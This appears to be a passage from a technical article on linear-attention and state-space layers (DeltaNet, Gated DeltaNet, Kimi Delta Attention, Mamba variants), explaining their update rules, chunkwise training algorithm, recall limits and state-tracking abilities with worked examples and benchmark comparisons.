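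The exponential can also be written as $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, but its $\phi$ has infinitely many features, so no finite matrix reproduces the softmax exactly. Simpler similarity measures separate strong matches from weak ones less sharply. If one key scores 5 and another scores 1, the exponential weights them at about 55 to 1, and the raw dot product at only 5 to 1. Squaring the dot product would give 25 to 1, but for keys of size 128 it needs $128^2=16{,}384$ features. If the values also have size 128, the matrix would hold 2.1 million numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 8,192 tokens.

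Katharopoulos and colleagues chose an easily computed $\phi$ that returns $x+1$ for positive entries and $e^x$ for negative ones. Their models came close to softmax Transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. That figure probably overstates the speedup, because they count a Transformer's work per generated token as growing with the square of the length of the sequence so far, which is only true without a KV cache.

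Most later designs also drop the denominator, because it can make the computation numerically unstable, and many drop $\phi$ as well, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explain. What remains is very short:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

With keys and values of size 128, $S_t$ holds 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The layer doesn't store individual keys or values, so a read returns the sum of all past values, each scaled by the dot product of its key with the query.

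*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that, apart from the denominator, this rule matches a design Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s, in which one network learns to change the weights of another while both are running. Plain linear attention performs much worse than full attention on language, and most work on it since 2020 has gone into changing how the layer updates $S_t$.

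### Decay, and the link to state space models

A plain sum keeps everything with equal weight, so old text crowds out new text. The simplest remedy is to shrink the matrix a little before each write:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top$$

RetNet sets $\alpha$ in advance for each head. Mamba-2 computes $\alpha_t$ from each token. Gated Linear Attention (GLA) computes a separate number for each row of the matrix, one for each entry, or "channel", of the key.

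Letting the decay depend on the token clearly improves a model's predictions. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. GLA, which uses token-dependent decay, had a perplexity of 17.22 on Wikipedia text, lower than the 18.64 of RetNet, which uses a fixed decay, even though RetNet's state was twice as large.

Unrolling the update shows what the decay does to the weights. At position $t$, the value from token $j$ has the weight

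$$\left(\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{j+1}\right)\,(q_t\cdot k_j)$$

This is an attention score multiplied by all the decays since token $j$. A state space model can give the same expression. If a channel's state follows $h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t$ and the output is $y_t=C_t^\top h_t$, then input $x_j$ contributes to output $y_t$ with weight $C_t^\top A_t\cdots A_{j+1}B_j$. When $A_t$ is a single number $a_t$ times the identity matrix, as in Mamba-2, this weight equals $(a_t\cdots a_{j+1})(C_t\cdot B_j)$. So $C$ acts as the query, $B$ as the key and $x$ as the value, and the two layers compute the same function.

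A program can compute the layer either as a recurrence, in linear time, or as a table of attention scores multiplied entry by entry by a table of decays, in quadratic time. Both methods give the same result, an equivalence Dao and Gu call state space duality.

They also prove a more general theorem that places no restriction on $A_t$. Applying any SSM with state size $N$ to a text is the same as multiplying the text by a lower-triangular matrix in which every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, meaning that at most $N$ of the block's rows are linearly independent. So everything later tokens receive from earlier ones must pass through $N$ numbers per channel. In the other direction, they prove that any $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ attention with a fast recurrence must be an SSM.

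These results don't cover softmax attention, so the title of their paper, *Transformers are SSMs*, is broader than their theorems. They acknowledge in a footnote that the connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention".

### Interference and the delta rule

Decay removes information by age. It doesn't prevent interference, where two stored pairs corrupt each other because their keys overlap.

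In a small example of the problem, keys have two entries and each value is a single number, so the state is a list of two numbers. Storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) makes the state (3, 0). Storing 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8) adds (3, 4), and the state becomes (6, 4). Reading with the first key now returns 6 instead of 3, and reading with the second returns 6.8 instead of 5. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so each read adds 0.6 times the other value.

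Keys at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), don't interfere with each other, but at most $d$ vectors with $d$ entries can all be at right angles. Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear attention layer must make retrieval errors once it has stored more than $d$ pairs. Halving the state before the second write would change the two answers to 4.5 and 5.9. Both are closer to the correct values, but halving would also weaken every other stored pair by half.

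Their remedy was the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. The layer first reads the state with the new key, then stores only the difference between the result and the correct value. In the example, the state (3, 0) returns $3\times 0.6=1.8$ for the second key. The correct value is 5, so the layer writes the missing 3.2 under that key, which adds (1.92, 2.56) and changes the state to (4.92, 2.56). The second key now returns exactly 5, and the first returns 4.92, which is better than 6 but still far from 3.

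A state of (3, 4) would store both pairs, returning 3 and 5 without error. The delta rule doesn't reach this state because each update corrects the answer for only one key, by moving the state along that key. If both pairs appeared again, the error for the first key would fall from 1.92 to 0.69, but a text may mention a fact only once.

In general form, the update is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top=\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

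The layer computes the write strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token; in the example it was 1. The layer also scales keys to length 1, so that when $\beta_t = 1$ the matrix $I-k_tk_t^\top$ erases what the state holds in the direction of the new key and leaves the other $d-1$ directions unchanged. This helps most when a key comes back with a new value, as when a program changes a variable from 3 to 5. Looking up the variable then returns 5 with the delta rule, instead of the 8 that plain addition would give.

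Schlag and colleagues' layer became known as DeltaNet. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared it with GLA on a test of extracting fields from PDF documents. At 340 million parameters, with states of equal size, DeltaNet scored 12.8% and GLA scored 7.3%. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet scored 17.2% and GLA, with a state twice as large as DeltaNet's, scored 22.3%. The researchers attribute the reversal to state size. So the delta rule makes better use of a state of a given size, but this doesn't make up for having a smaller state.

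### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

DeltaNet can erase only one direction per token, so it is slow to clear its state when the text moves on to a new subject. A decay clears everything at once, but indiscriminately. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two:

$$S_t=\alpha_t\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

With $\alpha_t$ near 0 the layer wipes the state, and with $\alpha_t=1$ it is DeltaNet.

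Their retrieval tests, on models with 1.3 billion parameters, show why both parts are useful. Each test hides one item in filler text, and the model has to retrieve it at the end. With repetitive filler and about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet found the item 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. With ordinary prose as filler and about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet dropped to 18.6%, while Mamba-2 reached 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Repetitive filler gives a layer little to store, so it can do well without clearing out old pairs. Prose keeps adding new pairs, so the layer needs a way to remove old ones. At 8,000 tokens of prose, even Gated DeltaNet found the item only 29.6% of the time.

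Gated DeltaNet has one decay per head for each token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate decay for each key channel, as GLA does:

$$S_t=\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a list of numbers, and $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ multiplies each row of the state by the corresponding number. For example, the state (3, 4) returns 3 for the key (1, 0) and 5 for the key (0.6, 0.8). A single decay of 0.5 turns the state into (1.5, 2), which halves both answers. Separate decays of 1 and 0.5 turn the original state into (3, 2), which still returns 3 for the first key but returns 3.4 for the second. A trained layer can therefore keep some facts for a whole document while others fade within a few sentences, if it has learned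 to put them in different channels.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a blog post on Moonshot's later model, explains why the decay applies to keys rather than values. A query addresses the state through its rows, so fading a row weakens what the layer stored under keys pointing in that direction. Fading a column would shrink the same entry of every stored value, which only changes the scale of the output. With a single decay, the layer can fade or erase first and get the same result. With separate decays, the order changes the result, and KDA fades first.

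*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides evidence for the finer decay from outside Moonshot. In its experiments on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered training loss by about 0.02, raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, and raised scores on a harder general-knowledge test by 5 points. These gains are fairly large for such a small drop in loss, and benchmark scores at this scale are noisy, so the loss is probably the better guide.

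*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA still uses one number, $\beta_t$, to set both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design, sets the two amounts separately, with an erase strength for each key channel and a write strength for each value channel. If all these strengths are equal, the update rule reduces to KDA's.

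### The chunkwise algorithm

All these rules compute each state from the one before, which suits decoding but is too slow for training and prefill. A parallel scan like Mamba's doesn't really help with the delta rule, because merging two steps would mean multiplying two $d\times d$ matrices and storing matrices of that size for every position.

The standard solution is to work in chunks of $C$ tokens, usually 64 or 128, as Mamba-2 does. Let the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the queries, keys and values of one chunk, and let $S$ be the state at its start. For plain linear attention,

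$$O=QS+\left(QK^\top\odot M\right)V,\qquad S_{\text{next}}=S+K^\top V$$

The first term of $O$ is the contribution from all earlier chunks. The second is a small attention computation within the chunk, where $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that hides later tokens and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a text of $n$ tokens, this takes on the order of $nCd+nd^2$ operations, which is linear in $n$ because $C$ is fixed. Setting $C=1$ gives the original recurrence, and setting $C=n$ gives the full quadratic table.

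The delta rule is harder, because what a token writes depends on what the tokens before it in the same chunk have written. Yang, Wang and colleagues solved this by computing all the corrections in a chunk together. Let $u_i$ be the corrected value that token $i$ writes under its key, which was 3.2 for the second token in the example. Then

$$u_i=\beta_i\Big(v_i-S^\top k_i-\sum_{j<i}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,u_j\Big)$$

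The formula needs only the state at the start of the chunk and the dot products between keys. In the example, the starting state is empty, so $u_1=3$ and $u_2=5-0.6\times 3=3.2$. For a whole chunk this is a system of $C$ linear equations in which each unknown depends only on earlier ones:

$$\left(I+\mathrm{lower}\!\left(\mathrm{Diag}(\beta)\,KK^\top\right)\right)U=\mathrm{Diag}(\beta)\,(V-KS)$$

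The function "lower" keeps the entries below the diagonal and sets the rest to zero. Such a system is quick to solve from the top row down. The layer then uses $U$ in place of $V$ in the two formulas for plain linear attention, which gives the same result as the token-by-token loop, apart from rounding.

This algorithm is the main reason the delta rule is now widely used. The 2021 version of DeltaNet processed one token at a time, so researchers tried it only on small models. With the chunkwise version, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet about as fast as GLA and much faster than Mamba. Its perplexity was 16.87, level with a Transformer's 16.85 and better than Mamba's 17.06. But in a larger test, after a trillion tokens of training, a 3-billion-parameter DeltaNet averaged 59.8% on six benchmarks, while a Transformer trained with the same recipe averaged 62.3%.

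The chunked computation can also include decay. If each token has a single decay, a program can compute the table of scores first and then multiply each score by the decays between its two tokens. Separate decays for each channel have to go inside the dot product. The usual method multiplies each query by the total decay since the start of the chunk and divides each key by the total decay up to that key. The division produces very large numbers when a channel's total decay is close to zero.

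GLA avoids this by doing part of the computation with logarithms at full precision, which is slow. Kimi K3's version of KDA instead limits the decay so that each channel keeps at least $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of its previous value at each step. With chunks of 16 tokens, the largest factor is $e^{80}$, about $5.5\times 10^{34}$, which fits within the range of a 32-bit floating-point number.

Restricting the erase step also saves computation. In the broader family that KDA belongs to, a layer may read old content along one vector and remove it along another. KDA uses the key for both, which roughly doubles the speed, according to the blog post on Kimi K3. The way a layer is programmed affects its speed at least as much. NVIDIA's own programs for four delta-rule layers compute the layer's output up to 7.1 times as fast as the open-source reference programs on the same chip, according to *cuDNN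 Linear Attention* (Park, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

### The state as a small model trained while reading

Widrow and Hoff's rule was a training method, and it still is one here. The matrix $S$ can be seen as the weights of a tiny linear model that takes a key as input and should output the matching value. Its error on the current token is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(S)=\tfrac12\left\lVert S^\top k_t-v_t\right\rVert^2$$

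One step of gradient descent on this loss, with learning rate $\beta_t$, is exactly the DeltaNet update. In this view, the model has two sets of weights. Ordinary training produces the large set, which then stays fixed and determines the keys, values and learning rate. The small set starts at zero for each new text and changes with every token. Yu Sun and colleagues named this idea test-time training in 2024.

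Plain linear attention fits the same description with a different loss, $-(S^\top k_t)\cdot v_t$, which is lower when the output points in the same direction as the value. The gradient of this loss doesn't depend on $S$, so the layer writes every pair at full strength, even when the state already returns the right value. This is why the repeated key in the earlier example returned 8. Decay corresponds to weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's weights small during training.

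Two other well-known recurrent designs fit this scheme. The matrix layer of xLSTM, called mLSTM, has separate gates for keeping ($f_t$) and writing ($i_t$) but no delta rule. It retains a version of Katharopoulos and colleagues' denominator, with a floor of 1 to prevent division by very small numbers. RWKV-7, from an open-source project, has a decay for each channel and an erase step like KDA's. It erases along a separately scaled version of the key ($\kappa_t$), with an erase strength for each channel ($b_t$).

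| Layer | State update | Decay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | none | direction |
| RetNet | $S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | fixed number | direction |
| Mamba-2 | $S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\Delta_t\,k_tv_t^\top$ | one number per token | direction |
| GLA | $S_t=\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | one per key channel | direction |
| mLSTM (xLSTM) | $S_t=f_tS_{t-1}+i_t\,k_tv_t^\top$ | one number per token | direction |
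| DeltaNet | $S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ | none | squared error |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ | one number per token | squared error |
| KDA | $S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ | one per key channel | squared error |
| RWKV-7 | $S_t=(\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)-(b_t\odot\kappa_t)\kappa_t^\top)S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | one per key channel | squared error |

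A rule further down the table does not necessarily perform better. xLSTM came first in Hartl and colleagues' comparison, even though it has no delta rule. Details outside the update rule can matter as much as the rule itself. In a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet, changing only how the layer scales its keys and queries lowered perplexity from 31.12 to 28.03. That drop is larger than the differences between DeltaNet, GLA and Mamba at that size, which were all within about 1.3 points of one another.

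If the state is a model, it doesn't have to be a linear one. A linear state that returns 3 for the key (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 1) has to return 7 for (1, 1), whatever value the text pairs with that key. A small neural network has no such constraint. Sun and colleagues tried a network with two layers as the state. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, uses a network of one or more layers with weights $W$, and adds momentum, so that a surprising token also affects the updates after it:

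$$W_t=(1-a_t)\,W_{t-1}+m_t,\qquad m_t=\eta_t\,m_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(W_{t-1})$$

The numbers $a_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\theta_t$ set the forgetting, the momentum and the learning rate, respectively. With a linear memory and no momentum, Titans differs from Gated DeltaNet only in measuring the error before the decay instead of after it.

The drawback is slower training. The exact chunkwise solution for the delta rule requires a linear state. When the state is a neural network, processing a chunk in parallel requires computing every token's gradient from the weights at the start of the chunk, so each token's update doesn't reflect the corrections from other tokens in that chunk. If the two tokens of the example share a chunk, the layer measures both errors against an empty state, writes 3 and 5 in full, and ends up at (6, 4), the same as plain addition. Smaller chunks reduce the problem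 but use the GPU less efficiently. That may be one reason the recent open models that Park and colleagues list all use a linear state: Mamba-2 in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.8, and KDA in Kimi K3.

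## What can a fixed-size memory not do?

A recurrent state has to support two different abilities. Associative recall means returning the value that the text paired with a given key, such as the number next to a name in a phone book. State tracking means following a value through a series of updates, such as the order of three cups while someone keeps swapping them. Recall from a long phone book takes a lot of memory but almost no computation. Storing the order of three cups takes less than three bits, however long the swapping goes on, but each swap has to act on the result of the one before.

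Recurrent layers are at a disadvantage to full attention in recall. The simpler ones are about as limited as attention in state tracking, but some newer ones can solve state-tracking problems that attention can't.

### The counting argument

After a recurrent model has read a text, what it writes next depends only on its weights and its state. A state of 10 bits has 1,024 possible settings, so the model can give at most 1,024 different answers. Twenty coin tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a model with this state can repeat at most one in 1,024 of them correctly.

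Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general version. If the state has $b$ bits and the text is a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, then

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A model therefore needs about $L\log_2 D$ bits of memory to copy every string, and with one bit fewer it fails on at least half of them. This bound holds regardless of the update rule, the number of weights, or the amount of computation per token.

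Attention avoids the limit because its cache grows with the text. To copy a string, a Transformer can look for the last few tokens it wrote, find where they occurred in the original, and write the token that came next. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer Transformer can do this with a parameter count that grows only logarithmically with the string's length. Trained Transformers seem to use the same method. When the researchers planted a repeated sequence in the string, accuracy fell only when the repeat was five tokens or longer, as it would if the model were looking up the last five tokens.

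They also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In another test, models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, and all of them eventually copied strings in that range perfectly. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than that, while a Transformer with a suitable position encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

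Models trained on ordinary text show the same gap. The smallest Pythia Transformer, with 410 million parameters, copied passages of web text far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. It was also better at looking up a number in a phone book of 70 or more names. Yet the Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than the Pythia models of the same size, so perplexity does not reliably predict recall.

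### Most failures come long before the state is full

The counting argument explains little of this. A string of 100 random letters takes 470 bits, at 4.7 bits per letter, and would fit in thirty 16-bit numbers. Mamba's state is far larger, but the model failed on strings only slightly longer than 50 letters. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the large pretrained Mamba models also had enough bits to store the passages they failed to copy.

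The mismatch is much greater in current models. Kimi K3 has about 207 MiB of recurrent matrices. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can be stored in 17 bits, so by counting alone these matrices have room for about 100 million tokens. Ordinary text is predictable enough to compress to about three bits per token, which would raise the figure to more than 500 million. Recall in recurrent layers breaks down at far shorter lengths. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) cites a test in which Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 7 billion parameters were much worse than Transformers at phone-book lookup with only about 1,000 tokens of context.

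Interference accounts for part of the difference. A linear-attention head with a 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 262,144 bits, enough for about 15,000 tokens at 17 bits each. But the head can store at most 128 key-value pairs without interference. It can store more with some error, which the model can tolerate because it only has to identify the right token. Each stored value is a vector of 2,048 bits, and identifying a token takes only 17, so this scheme uses about 120 times as much memory as a perfect code. A denser code would have to pack several tokens into each number, and the rounding at every decay and write would soon corrupt it.

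A factor of 120 still leaves 207 MiB with room for about 850,000 pairs, if every head stored different ones. The failures at 1,000 tokens must therefore come mostly from what the model learns to store. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by giving models a short sequence to find in a longer string and asking for what came after it. When the short sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came before the string, Mamba was perfect at every length tested and beat Transformers that used two common ways of handling position. If the short sequence comes first, the layer can ignore everything that doesn't match it. Otherwise the layer has to store the whole string in case any part is needed.

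Copying also depends on how much information the text contains. When the researchers shuffled the words of the web passages, which makes them harder to compress, every model got worse at copying them, and even the largest Mamba failed on every passage of 300 tokens. The state behaves as if it were nearly full, even though the text would fill only a small fraction of its bits. The counting argument sets an upper limit on recall, but better ways of storing information and training models could bring large gains before a model reaches that limit.

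### Recall in ordinary text

People rarely need a language model to copy random letters. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of recall in ordinary text. They trained 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile and compared attention mainly with Hyena, H3 and other layers built from convolutions and gates. Then they picked out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. If "Tim Rice" appears twice in a text, the second "Rice" is such a token, provided the pair is rare enough in the training data that the model is unlikely to have memorized it.

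Only 6.4% of tokens met this definition, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between attention and the other layers. With about 360 million parameters each, the Hyena model had a perplexity of 3.83 on these tokens and the attention model had 1.98. On all other tokens the two were almost level, at 10.75 and 10.62. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better on the recall tokens than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

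This was surprising, because Hyena and H3 had solved earlier tests of associative recall perfectly. Those tests had one query per text, always in the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2 and then has to answer several queries. For A, C, F, E, B, the right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. Attention solved this with vectors of 64 entries at every length up to 512 tokens. The convolutional models needed vectors with about as many entries as the text had tokens. The matching pair may be at any distance from the query, so a model with fixed filters needs more entries to cover a longer text.

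The 82% figure doesn't carry over to Mamba and later layers, which choose what to store by content. In scores the same group published in 2024 for models with 1.3 billion parameters, recall tokens account for only a little over a quarter of the gap between Mamba and a Transformer, calculated with the same formula. But Mamba still did much worse than the Transformer on tasks that depend on recall.

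### Does a larger state help?

Those scores come from *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained six types of layer on MQAR with states of different sizes, then tested them on texts four times as long as those in training. Within each type, a larger state nearly always gave better recall, but types with states of equal size could still differ a lot. Of the existing designs, Mamba had the best recall for its state size, and H3 and Hyena were far behind. The researchers also proved that to solve MQAR exactly, any recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

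Their own design, Based, combines linear attention with softmax attention over only the latest 64 or so tokens. The linear part approximates the exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series, $1 + x + x^2/2$, which needs many features and therefore a large state. Softmax attention over the short window compares neighboring tokens exactly, which linear attention does poorly. Based generated text 24 times as fast as a Transformer running FlashAttention-2. Its recall was better than Mamba's but much worse than the Transformer's.

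Two 2026 papers test newer layers on the same kinds of task. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues) tests KDA and an extended version of it, and Lahoti and colleagues compare Mamba-3 with competing layers.

| Comparison | Model | Fields from PDF documents | Facts from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 1.3 billion parameters, 10 billion training tokens | Transformer | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| | Based | 24.4% | 30.8% |
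| | Mamba | 12.9% | 25.9% |
| Lahoti and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Transformer | 58.4% | 48.9% |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| | Mamba-2 | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| | Mamba-3 | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| | Mamba-3, MIMO | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Siems and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | KDA | 30.4% | 49.6% |
| | KDA with attention in every fourth layer | 64.8% | 64.8% |

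Test formats and training data differ, so the scores are only comparable within each group. Even so, the 2024 pattern clearly persists. After two years of better update rules, no purely recurrent model comes close to attention at extracting fields from documents, even when the text is only about 2,000 tokens long. Adding a few attention layers closes the gap, which is why most developers now build hybrids. SSMs and linear attention can in principle carry information from the whole text, but when Liquid AI set up the search that produced LFM2, it classed them with the layers that handle only nearby text because their retrieval is weak.

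### Reasoning and searching

Wen and colleagues prove that writing out a chain of thought before answering, as models now usually do, doesn't remove the limit on recall. The reason is easier to see with two people. One reads the text and passes the state to the other, who only then receives the question. If the state has too few bits to settle every possible question, the second person will get some of them wrong. Writing notes first doesn't help, because the notes can contain only what was already in the state or the question.

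The limit also affects problems that don't look like recall. One example is deciding whether a network of points and connections is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. A Transformer can solve this by tracing the connections in its chain of thought, looking up the next one each time, while a recurrent model has to find them in its state. In experiments with very small models using a chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the networks grew from 16 to 64 points, and the Transformers did better throughout.

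Wen and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects recall, using 350 ordinary questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. A Transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid with only four attention layers all answered these questions correctly when given just those two paragraphs. The researchers then added up to six irrelevant paragraphs. When the paragraphs were in random order, the Mamba model's accuracy dropped the most, and the hybrid did much better. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all three models stayed accurate. The added length was the same in both cases, so Mamba's accuracy dropped because it had to keep the useful facts while reading more text, not because of the length alone.

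Access to the original text removes the limit. Wen and colleagues let a model write a search pattern and receive the first match from its own input. They prove that with such searches, or with a single attention layer at the end, even a very small recurrent model with a long enough chain of thought can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the tree experiment, searching brought every model close to perfect accuracy. But both methods store the whole text, so the memory is no longer fixed in size. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to search well.

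### State tracking in attention and simple recurrent layers

If three cups start in the order A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. A model that tracks the cups therefore has to account for the order of the swaps as well as their number.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argued in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that recurrent layers are not well suited to this, even though they process tokens in order. Their argument uses TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, but the number of steps from input to output stays the same. Earlier work had shown that Transformers can only solve problems in this class, because they process all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and colleagues proved the same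 of simple SSMs, and *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to models whose numerical precision grows with the length of the text. Tracking five objects through arbitrary reorderings lies outside TC⁰, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number. These multiplications give the same product in any order, so they can't represent a series of swaps, where the order matters.

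These proofs concern texts of unlimited length. Merging updates in pairs, as a parallel scan does, combines a million updates in about 20 rounds, so a Transformer with a few dozen layers could in principle follow them. Wen and colleagues mention several papers showing that Transformers are less limited when the length is bounded. In practice, it matters more whether training finds such a solution and whether the solution still works on texts longer than those in training.

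Some recurrent layers also fail at tasks well within TC⁰, such as parity, which means deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Mamba-2 does no better than guessing on this task. A layer could solve it by reversing the sign of a stored number at every 1, but Mamba-2 multiplies its state only by numbers between 0 and 1, which can't reverse the sign.

### Reflections and rotations

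An update multiplies the state by some factor in each of certain directions, and these factors are the eigenvalues of its matrix. In DeltaNet, the factor in the direction of the key is $1-\beta$, which is never negative with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed letting $\beta$ go up to 2, which allows factors down to −1. At $\beta=2$ the update is a reflection. For the key $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ it is

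$$I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two entries of the state. This small change lets one layer solve parity or follow any series of swaps, as long as each token makes at most one swap.

Moving three cups around in a circle takes two swaps. DeltaProduct, a 2025 design, can do this in one token because it applies several delta updates per token. Each update can act as a reflection, which can swap two objects. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and $n-1$ of them can produce any reordering of $n$ objects. The extra updates add computation for each token.

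Mamba-3 rotates its state directly, through complex eigenvalues. Lahoti and colleagues tested it on short problems and then on longer ones, with scores scaled so that guessing gives about 0. Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity, 98.5% on arithmetic modulo a small number, and 87.8% on the same arithmetic with brackets. Gated DeltaNet with the extended range scored 100%, 99.3% and 93.5%, and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, 47.8% and 0.9%. However, each rotation in Mamba-3 turns the same fixed pairs of entries, so the rotations give the same result in any order. Siems and colleagues cite a proof that a single layer of this type, at fixed precision, can track only systems in which the order of updates doesn't matter, so it can't track the cups.

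Their own design, Complex KDA, gets a rotation from a single delta update. It keeps KDA's update rule but lets the decays $\alpha_t$ range from −1 to 1 and $\beta_t$ from 0 to 2. A decay of −1 reflects the state along one coordinate, and the delta update then reflects it along the key. For instance, with $\beta=2$, $k=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and decays of −1 and 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

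which is a rotation by 90 degrees. Other keys give other angles. Gated DeltaNet can't do the same, because its single decay multiplies every row by the same number and so adds no second reflection. Both changes to KDA are necessary, since the eigenvalues stay real if either the decays or $\beta$ keep their usual range. The new layer runs at 96 to 97% of KDA's speed.

Siems and colleagues list how many layers are enough to follow the order of objects when each token can bring any reordering:

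| Layer, with $\beta$ up to 2 | Delta updates per token | Parity | Three objects | Four objects | Five or more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers |
| DeltaProduct | 2 | 1 layer | 1 layer | 1 layer | 3 layers |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 1 layer | 1 layer | 1 layer | 3 layers |

They also prove that a single layer of Complex KDA can't follow all reorderings of five objects if its updates never enlarge the state and the state takes only finitely many values. Merrill and colleagues' 2024 result still applies to Mamba and Mamba-2, but the last column shows that a few delta-rule layers with negative eigenvalues can solve a problem that, if the conjecture holds, no Transformer of fixed depth can solve at every length without a chain of thought.

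### What the layers learn

A layer that could track a state in theory may not learn to do so. Siems and colleagues trained single layers on series of up to 32 reorderings and tested them on longer ones. Complex KDA still worked well with three objects and with four, though its accuracy with four fell on very long series. Extending only the decays or only $\beta$ left the score with three objects near 0.2 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1, about what a model would get by tracking only whether the number of swaps was odd or even. In the successful layers, training had pushed $\beta$ close to 2 and the decays close to −1 or 1, as the theory predicts.

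The hardest task was to track the combined effect of a series of reorderings of five objects, drawn from the 60 that take an even number of swaps. This is the smallest such set for which the task lies outside TC⁰ under the conjecture. One layer of Complex KDA can represent the solution, but ordinary training failed to find it. A smaller model that started close to the known solution learned the task and worked on longer series, but its training schedule also differed, so the starting point may not be the only reason.

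Rounding errors can also build up over a long series of rotations, because a rotation preserves their length instead of shrinking them. The nonlinear updates in the LSTM and GRU can push a slightly wrong state back toward the right one, but they have to run one token at a time, which makes training slow.

### Where recurrent layers can exceed attention

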